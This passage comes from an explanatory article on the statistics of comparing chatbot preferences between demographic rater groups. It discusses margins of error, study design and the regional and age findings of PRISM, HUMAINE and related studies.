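| 200 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 4.7 points |
| 200 | 20 | 400 | 10 | 4.4 points |
| 800 | 5 | 20 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 800 | 5 | 400 | 10 | 2.8 points |

Recruiting more people and asking less of each reduces the margin of error most. With 200 raters per group, increasing the number of prompts from 20 to 100 reduces the margin noticeably, but going from 100 to 400 hardly changes it, because most of the remaining error comes from which people took part. With 800 raters per group, having only 20 prompts becomes the main limit on precision. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't bring the margin below 4.4 points with 20 prompts, or below 8.8 points if the gap varied by 20 points from prompt to prompt.

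Of the studies described above, DICES is limited by its number of raters and the five-country survey by its number of prompts. Each racial group in DICES had at most 25 raters for the dataset's 350 conversations. If those raters varied as much as the raters in this example, the margin would be at least 11 points however many conversations they rated. The survey had 3,000 people per country but only 60 prompts. Under the same assumptions, its margin would be about 2.8 points, and more than four fifths of the variance would come from the choice of prompts.

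The term for prompts belongs in the margin of error when the evaluator wants to generalise to similar prompts. An evaluator who claims only that two groups differ on these 20 prompts can leave it out. But readers usually take such a result as a claim about the groups in general, and the published margin would then be too small.

The number of ratings per prompt matters mainly for studying prompts one at a time. If each group's votes on a prompt are nearly even, the margin of error on the gap between groups for that prompt is about 44 percentage points with 10 raters per group, 22 with 40 and 10 with 200. An evaluator who wants to measure the overall gap and also have reliable results for some individual prompts could assign 10 raters per group to most prompts and 200 per group to a small random sample.

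The calculation is for one pair of models. A rater who ranks four answers to a prompt supplies comparisons for six pairs, which costs less than six separate studies. But no realistic budget would cover 4,000 ratings per group for every pair in a study as large as Petrova and colleagues' study. It therefore makes sense to limit a group comparison to a few models, as PRISM-X did.

### Dividing the budget between own and shared prompts

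Suppose each group has 200 raters who each have time for 20 prompts, the shared list has 400 prompts, and A's win rate varies by 20 points from one prompt to another. The evaluator can choose how many of the 20 prompts each rater writes.

| Own prompts per rater | Shared prompts per rater | Margin on the as-used difference | Margin on the same-prompt difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5.9 points | 4.5 points |
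| 10 | 10 | 4.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 16 | 4 | 4.5 points | 5.6 points |

Splitting raters' time evenly between their own prompts and shared ones widens the margins of error only slightly. Even if raters spent all their time on one kind, the margin for that kind would still be about 4.4 points, because much of the error comes from the choice of people. Writing a prompt takes longer than reading one, so an evaluator may want somewhat fewer own prompts. The evaluator should shift time towards own prompts if the decision depends mainly on satisfaction in use, and towards shared ones if the claim is about taste.

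The same people should rate both their own prompts and the shared ones. The as-used difference minus the same-prompt difference is the part of the gap that disappears when everyone judges the same prompts. If each rater likes A equally on both kinds of prompt, that liking cancels in the subtraction, and the even split gives a margin of 3.8 points. With the same number of ratings, the margin would be 8.7 points if half of the raters judged only their own prompts and the other half judged only shared ones. Real raters' likings will vary somewhat between the two kinds of prompt, so the advantage will be smaller.

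The crossed design also needs enough prompts from each group. It estimates the effect of the prompts by comparing two separate samples of them, so the variation from one prompt to another doesn't cancel. With 20 prompts from each group, the margin of error on that estimate would be at least 12 points, however many people rated them. With 200 from each, the minimum falls to about 4 points.

Raters should write their own prompts before they see the shared list. Participants in Community Alignment worked in the opposite order, and someone who has just read several chatbot-written prompts may imitate their subjects or style. Writing first also gives the evaluator time to build the list from the participants' prompts. However, tiredness or practice then affects the shared prompts more. This effect cancels in a comparison between groups only if it is equal in both, and it may not be. Zhang and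 colleagues report that participants over 55 had much more trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Holding the two stages on different days would reduce tiredness, but some people won't return, so the evaluator should check whether one group loses more members than the other.

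## Judging published claims that groups prefer different chatbots

Few published comparisons of rater groups use a design that separates raters from prompts. Anyone who reads that older people or Africans prefer a certain chatbot therefore usually has to judge the claim from a participant-driven evaluation. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Who wrote the prompts? If every group rated the same prompts, topics can't explain the gap, and sampling noise is the main thing left to check.
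2. Do the topic mixes differ by group? A breakdown of topics for the whole sample doesn't answer this.
3. Did the analysis allow the gap between two models to change with the topic? An adjustment that raises or lowers every model equally on a topic leaves the ranking as it was.
4. Is there overlap? If one group hardly ever asks about a subject, no analysis can show how it would judge answers on that subject.
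5. Is the gap larger than sampling noise? For a change in rank, the benchmark is how far models move in random samples of the same size.

A reader can first check whether chance alone would produce the gap, because then it needs no other explanation. If a paper doesn't rule out that the groups asked about different topics, its result can still be a valid difference in which chatbots the groups prefer for their own questions. That helps in choosing a model for people who ask similar things, but it isn't yet evidence that the groups differ in taste.

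### PRISM's regional rankings

Kirk and colleagues give three examples of PRISM's ranking changing with participants' location. Google's palm-2 ranks four places lower among participants in the United States than it does overall, Meta's llama-7b ranks seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral's mistral-7b ranks seven places higher in Africa. The main text gives these shifts without margins of error. They are also extremes, since the chart behind them shows each model's largest rise and largest fall across the groups.

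In PRISM, results varied a great deal between samples of 100 people, and many of its rater groups are about that size or smaller. In the balanced subset, 100 people supply about 270 comparisons of each model with other models, from roughly 90 conversations. This gives each model's overall win rate a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Suppose the true win rates of the 21 models were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, 1.5 points apart. Chance would then move a model in the middle of the ranking by a little over two places on average, and the model that moved furthest would typically shift by five or six. Anyone who searched three regions of 100 raters each for the largest move would often find a move of seven places, even if people there had the same tastes as everyone else and asked the same questions.

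The American group is larger because a census-matched sample needed at least 300 people. With 300 people and the same spacing, the largest move due to chance would be three or four places, so palm-2's fall is unremarkable too.

The spacing between the models is invented, and if it were twice as wide, chance would move them only about half as many places. An analyst could use PRISM's data to settle whether chance explains the regional shifts without assuming any spacing, by drawing random samples of each region's size from all participants and counting how often any model moves seven places. Until someone reports that count, the shifts are weak evidence of any difference between regions, whether in taste or in topics.

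Even if the count showed that the shifts were too large to be chance, their cause would still be unclear. People from varied backgrounds contributed to all 22 topics, so there is some overlap. But balancing the conversation types still leaves regional differences in topic, and the ranking method has no term that lets a model's strength change with the topic. Mistral-7b's rise in Africa could therefore reflect what African participants asked, how they judged the answers, or both.

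PRISM's regional labels are also too broad. Most regions include participants from only a few countries, so a result for "Asia" describes a small and unusual set of English-speaking Asians.

### When one group chooses for everyone

In Kirk and colleagues' welfare experiment, a group of participants picks one model for everybody. They ran it separately for the American and British census-matched samples. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample, and others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it had scored highest on average. Kirk and colleagues then measured how well that model suited the whole national sample, and how well it suited people who weren't men, people who weren't white and people under 45. They measured welfare in two ways, by the average score a model received and by how often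 participants gave it the highest score in the opening round.

Small samples more often chose a model that served people worse, partly because the average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, so in a sample of ten, only about seven people rated each model. Samples from one group tended to choose less well for people outside it. A hundred white Americans appeared to choose better for the whole population than a representative hundred did, but worse for people who weren't white.

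The experiment doesn't show whether the groups have different preferences or had different conversations, because each group scored answers to its own prompts. The earlier example of controversial and everyday prompts shows how different conversations alone could produce the result. If group 1 chooses for everyone, it picks model B, which wins 54% of the comparisons on group 1's prompts. On group 2's prompts, B wins 36% and A wins 64%, so group 2 gets a model with a win rate 28 points lower, even though both groups judge every kind of prompt alike.

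An evaluator deciding whom to recruit hardly needs to know whether groups prefer different chatbots because they have different tastes or because they ask different questions. Leaving out a group loses both its tastes and its questions, and either loss can lead to a worse choice of model for that group. But the distinction matters to someone who wants to use the experiment to argue that women need a different chatbot from men.

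In the same experiment, the most popular model among Americans received the highest opening score in 45% of the conversations where it was one of the four on offer, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no one model is likely to satisfy everyone's preferences. That seems right, but the 45% is a share of conversations, and one person may prefer different models for different prompts. Even if everyone had identical tastes, the top model would fall well short of 100% if one model were best at recipes and another at religion.

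### HUMAINE and the effect of age

Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, recruited 23,404 participants through the company for their HUMAINE study. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and were paid £9 an hour. The researchers divided each country's participants into three age bands (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over), four ethnic groups, and either three political groups (United States) or five (United Kingdom), which makes 22 groups in all.

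Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style. The median conversation had six turns. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, checked for one-word messages and other signs of low effort. Petrova and colleagues removed participants who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

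The ranking comes from a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. Its main equation is

A's advantage over B = (A's base strength − B's base strength) + (1/√3) × (rater's adjustments for A − rater's adjustments for B)

A rater's adjustment for a model is the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age band, ethnicity and politics. The factor 1/√3 keeps their sum on the same scale as a single number. Petrova and colleagues designed the equation to credit a preference to the right attribute when, for example, young people are more often Democrats. But it has no term for topic, so any effect of what young people ask ends up in the adjustments for age or another attribute.

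The equation also has no term for individual raters, but repeated votes from the same person probably didn't distort the results much. The 119,890 published judgements cover five questions per comparison, so there were about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per participant. With only one conversation from a person, though, we can't tell how they would judge answers on another subject.

The central result on groups is the average number of places between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank, ignoring direction.

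| Attribute | Groups | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Age | three in each country | 2.8 places |
| Politics | three in the US, five in the UK | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | four in each country | 1.3 places |

Individual models' rankings varied more by age. Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 ranked first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's gemini-2.5-pro, the overall leader, ranked higher among the older group than the younger one.

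### Is the age result more than noise?

A shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a small change in votes. If the win rates of 28 models were evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, a change of about 3 percentage points would move a model that far. In HUMAINE, the margins of error overlap heavily below the top two models, and many of the lower models are statistically indistinguishable.

Comparing the results for age with those for ethnicity and politics helps check whether the age effect is due to chance. The 22 groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so the raw sampling error should be about as large for all three attributes, yet age moved the ranks roughly twice as far. This check is imperfect because the statistical model uses partial pooling, which estimates how much each attribute matters and pulls its adjustments harder towards zero when it seems to matter little. Adjustments for age therefore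 keep more of their noise than those for ethnicity, and chance may account for more than 1.3 of the 2.8 places.

In both countries, Magistral ranked lower among older participants and gemini-2.5-pro ranked higher. Chance would be unlikely to produce this pattern in two separate samples, but the published equations have no term for country, so it is unclear how independent the two countries' age rankings are. The main text also gives no uncertainty interval for the average shift of 2.8 places. An analyst could shuffle the age bands among participants, refit the statistical model and see how often the average shift reaches 2.8 places by chance.

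Chatbot preferences seem likely to differ by age when people ask their own questions. Prolific's *Product Updates* reports that age was still the largest source of disagreement when the leaderboard had grown to nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models. This is weaker evidence than a replication, because most of those evaluators were probably in the original study.

### What the age result supports

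In a summary on Prolific's website, Petrova and colleagues describe preference as "genuinely heterogeneous". Their paper doesn't establish that the differences between groups are differences in taste. It reports conversation topics only for the whole sample, so a reader can't tell whether younger and older people asked about different things. Information seeking made up 71.5% of conversations and personal advice 10.5%, but the paper doesn't break these figures down by age either. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control how complex the tasks were.

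If the age bands asked about a similar mix of topics, or if the models' relative performance hardly changed from one topic to another, different tastes would be the natural explanation for the gap. Otherwise, topics could account for some of the gap or hide part of a larger difference in taste.

A single topic could noticeably change a model's rank. Suppose health made up 20% of older people's conversations and 8% of younger people's, and gemini-2.5-pro's win rate was 15 points higher on health than on everything else. Its win rate would then be 1.8 points higher among older people even if both age groups judged alike. With the spacing used above, that is between one and two places. An average shift of 2.8 places across all the models would need larger differences on several subjects. The bound on the composition part doesn't rule these out, since it is 3 points if the topic mixes are 0.15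 apart and win rates vary by 20 points between topics.

On task performance and reasoning, the share of ties rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest, but on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% in all age groups. If older people were simply more reluctant to choose, ties should have become more common on style as well. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should accomplish. But the figures also fit the alternative raised earlier, that older people asked more questions that the models answered similarly, provided those answers still differed in style.

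Petrova and colleagues have released the dataset, including information about the conversations, so other researchers can start by comparing the subjects of the three age bands and then see whether the order of the models changes with the subject. The labels may need tidying, since the paper reports 41 subjects although GPT-4.1's instructions listed only 20. With 20 subjects, three age bands and 28 models, each combination would have an average of about 29 comparisons between that model and its rivals. That is too few to interpret each combination separately, but enough for a regression with subject-by-model terms or a rough Kitagawa decomposition on a handful of merged subjects. Either analysis would still assume that people who choose a subject judge answers about it as the rest of their age group would.

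### Groups defined by what people type

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the HUMAINE votes, divided by ethnic group, and votes from LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. Its method gives each model a probability of serving a user, as an alternative to choosing a single winner, and sets the probabilities so that the group with the worst result does as well as possible. On LMArena, a standard version of the method gave all the probability to gemini-2.5-pro. The robust version divided it among four models because gemini-2.5-pro did less well in some groups.

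The LMArena groups are defined by the language of the prompt, the only identifier in the data. A Polish speaker who types in English counts as a member of the English group, and no group rates answers to another group's prompts. A model that writes clumsy Polish will lose in the Polish group whatever Polish people like, so a difference between these groups can't be separated into the effects of raters' tastes and of their prompts.

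That is no objection to the method, which aims to protect people from a model that works badly for their kind of use. A company could also use the result more directly, by having software detect the language of each prompt and send Polish prompts to the model that does best in Polish, instead of choosing a model by lottery.

Khalaf and colleagues report that, for the five pairs of models on which language groups disagreed most, two groups drawn at random had opposite favourites 42% to 47% of the time. Two equally good models would produce a rate of about 50%, because chance would decide the favourite in each group. A high reversal rate can therefore mean either that groups strongly disagree or that nobody has much of a preference. The size of each group's majority would show which is the case.

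Tests on votes that the method hadn't used are better evidence. On these votes, the robust version raised the worst group's win rate on both LMArena and HUMAINE, and modestly lowered the win rates of the groups that were doing best. Differences that were pure noise wouldn't carry over to new votes, though spreading the probability over several good models may also have helped by making the choice less sensitive to chance. Since the new votes came with the same groups' prompts, the improvement supports an as-used difference but doesn't show whether the raters or their prompts caused it. For HUMAINE, Khalaf and colleagues describe no adjustment for topic, and they grouped raters by ethnicity, so their test doesn't bear on the larger result for age.

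### A study that found no group differences

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, used PRISM to test whether groups differ in their preference for answers with a human-like tone. Their score, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compare how probable the text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". A greeting such as "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. People who labelled samples of text broadly agreed with the scores.

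Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts, so a prompt that drew a chatty reply from every model couldn't distort the result. In PRISM, preferred answers were about 4% less human-like than rejected ones, the largest difference among the five preference datasets they studied. They found no statistically significant differences in this preference by race, gender, age or familiarity with chatbots.

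This is useful evidence against stereotypes, such as the idea that women want a warmer chatbot than men do. But a finding of no difference needs as much scrutiny as a finding of a difference, and the main text gives neither the size of the group differences nor their margins of error. The overall effect is small. If the sample divides into two equal groups, the gap between them has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a gap half as large as that effect would take about 16 times as many comparisons as detecting the effect itself. The groups in PRISM could therefore differ modestly in their taste for a human-like tone without the test detecting it.

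Asking about different topics could also hide a difference in taste between groups, because the preference for a less human-like tone changes with the subject. On greetings, preferred answers were 3% more human-like than rejected ones, although that reversal wasn't statistically significant. If two groups had identical tastes, but greetings made up a tenth of one group's prompts and none of the other's, the first group's preference for a less human-like tone would measure 3.3% instead of 4%. Greetings alone would not hide much, but other subjects might add to the effect.

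The result doesn't conflict with the regional or age rankings. Cheng and colleagues didn't test region, and tone is only one influence on which answer a person prefers. Two age groups could agree about tone but disagree about length, refusals or level of detail.

### Differences in what chatbots answer

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* measures how models answer questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics. It is easy to misread as evidence about preferences, but it doesn't measure what people prefer.

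The study found only small differences between groups. Where groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries for the two most distinct groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. In the other four subjects, models changed their answers to at most two questions in 50. Recommended salaries varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000. Conversation topic was generally the best predictor of these differences, ahead of the user's group and the many style features the study measured. For instance, younger people in PRISM talked more about finding work, and conversations about job search led to lower recommended salaries.

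This shows how a group's topics can change what its members get from a chatbot, even when the final question is the same. Topics may not explain most of the differences in how groups rank chatbots, though. Even for the models' own answers, adding topic to the study's regressions reduced the influence of demographic attributes by a median of only 15.1%. The true share could be larger, because PRISM's broad topics probably miss some of what people talked about and the type of regression divides influence among related predictors somewhat arbitrarily. But topic can be the best predictor of differences between individual conversations and still account for a modest part of the differences between groups.
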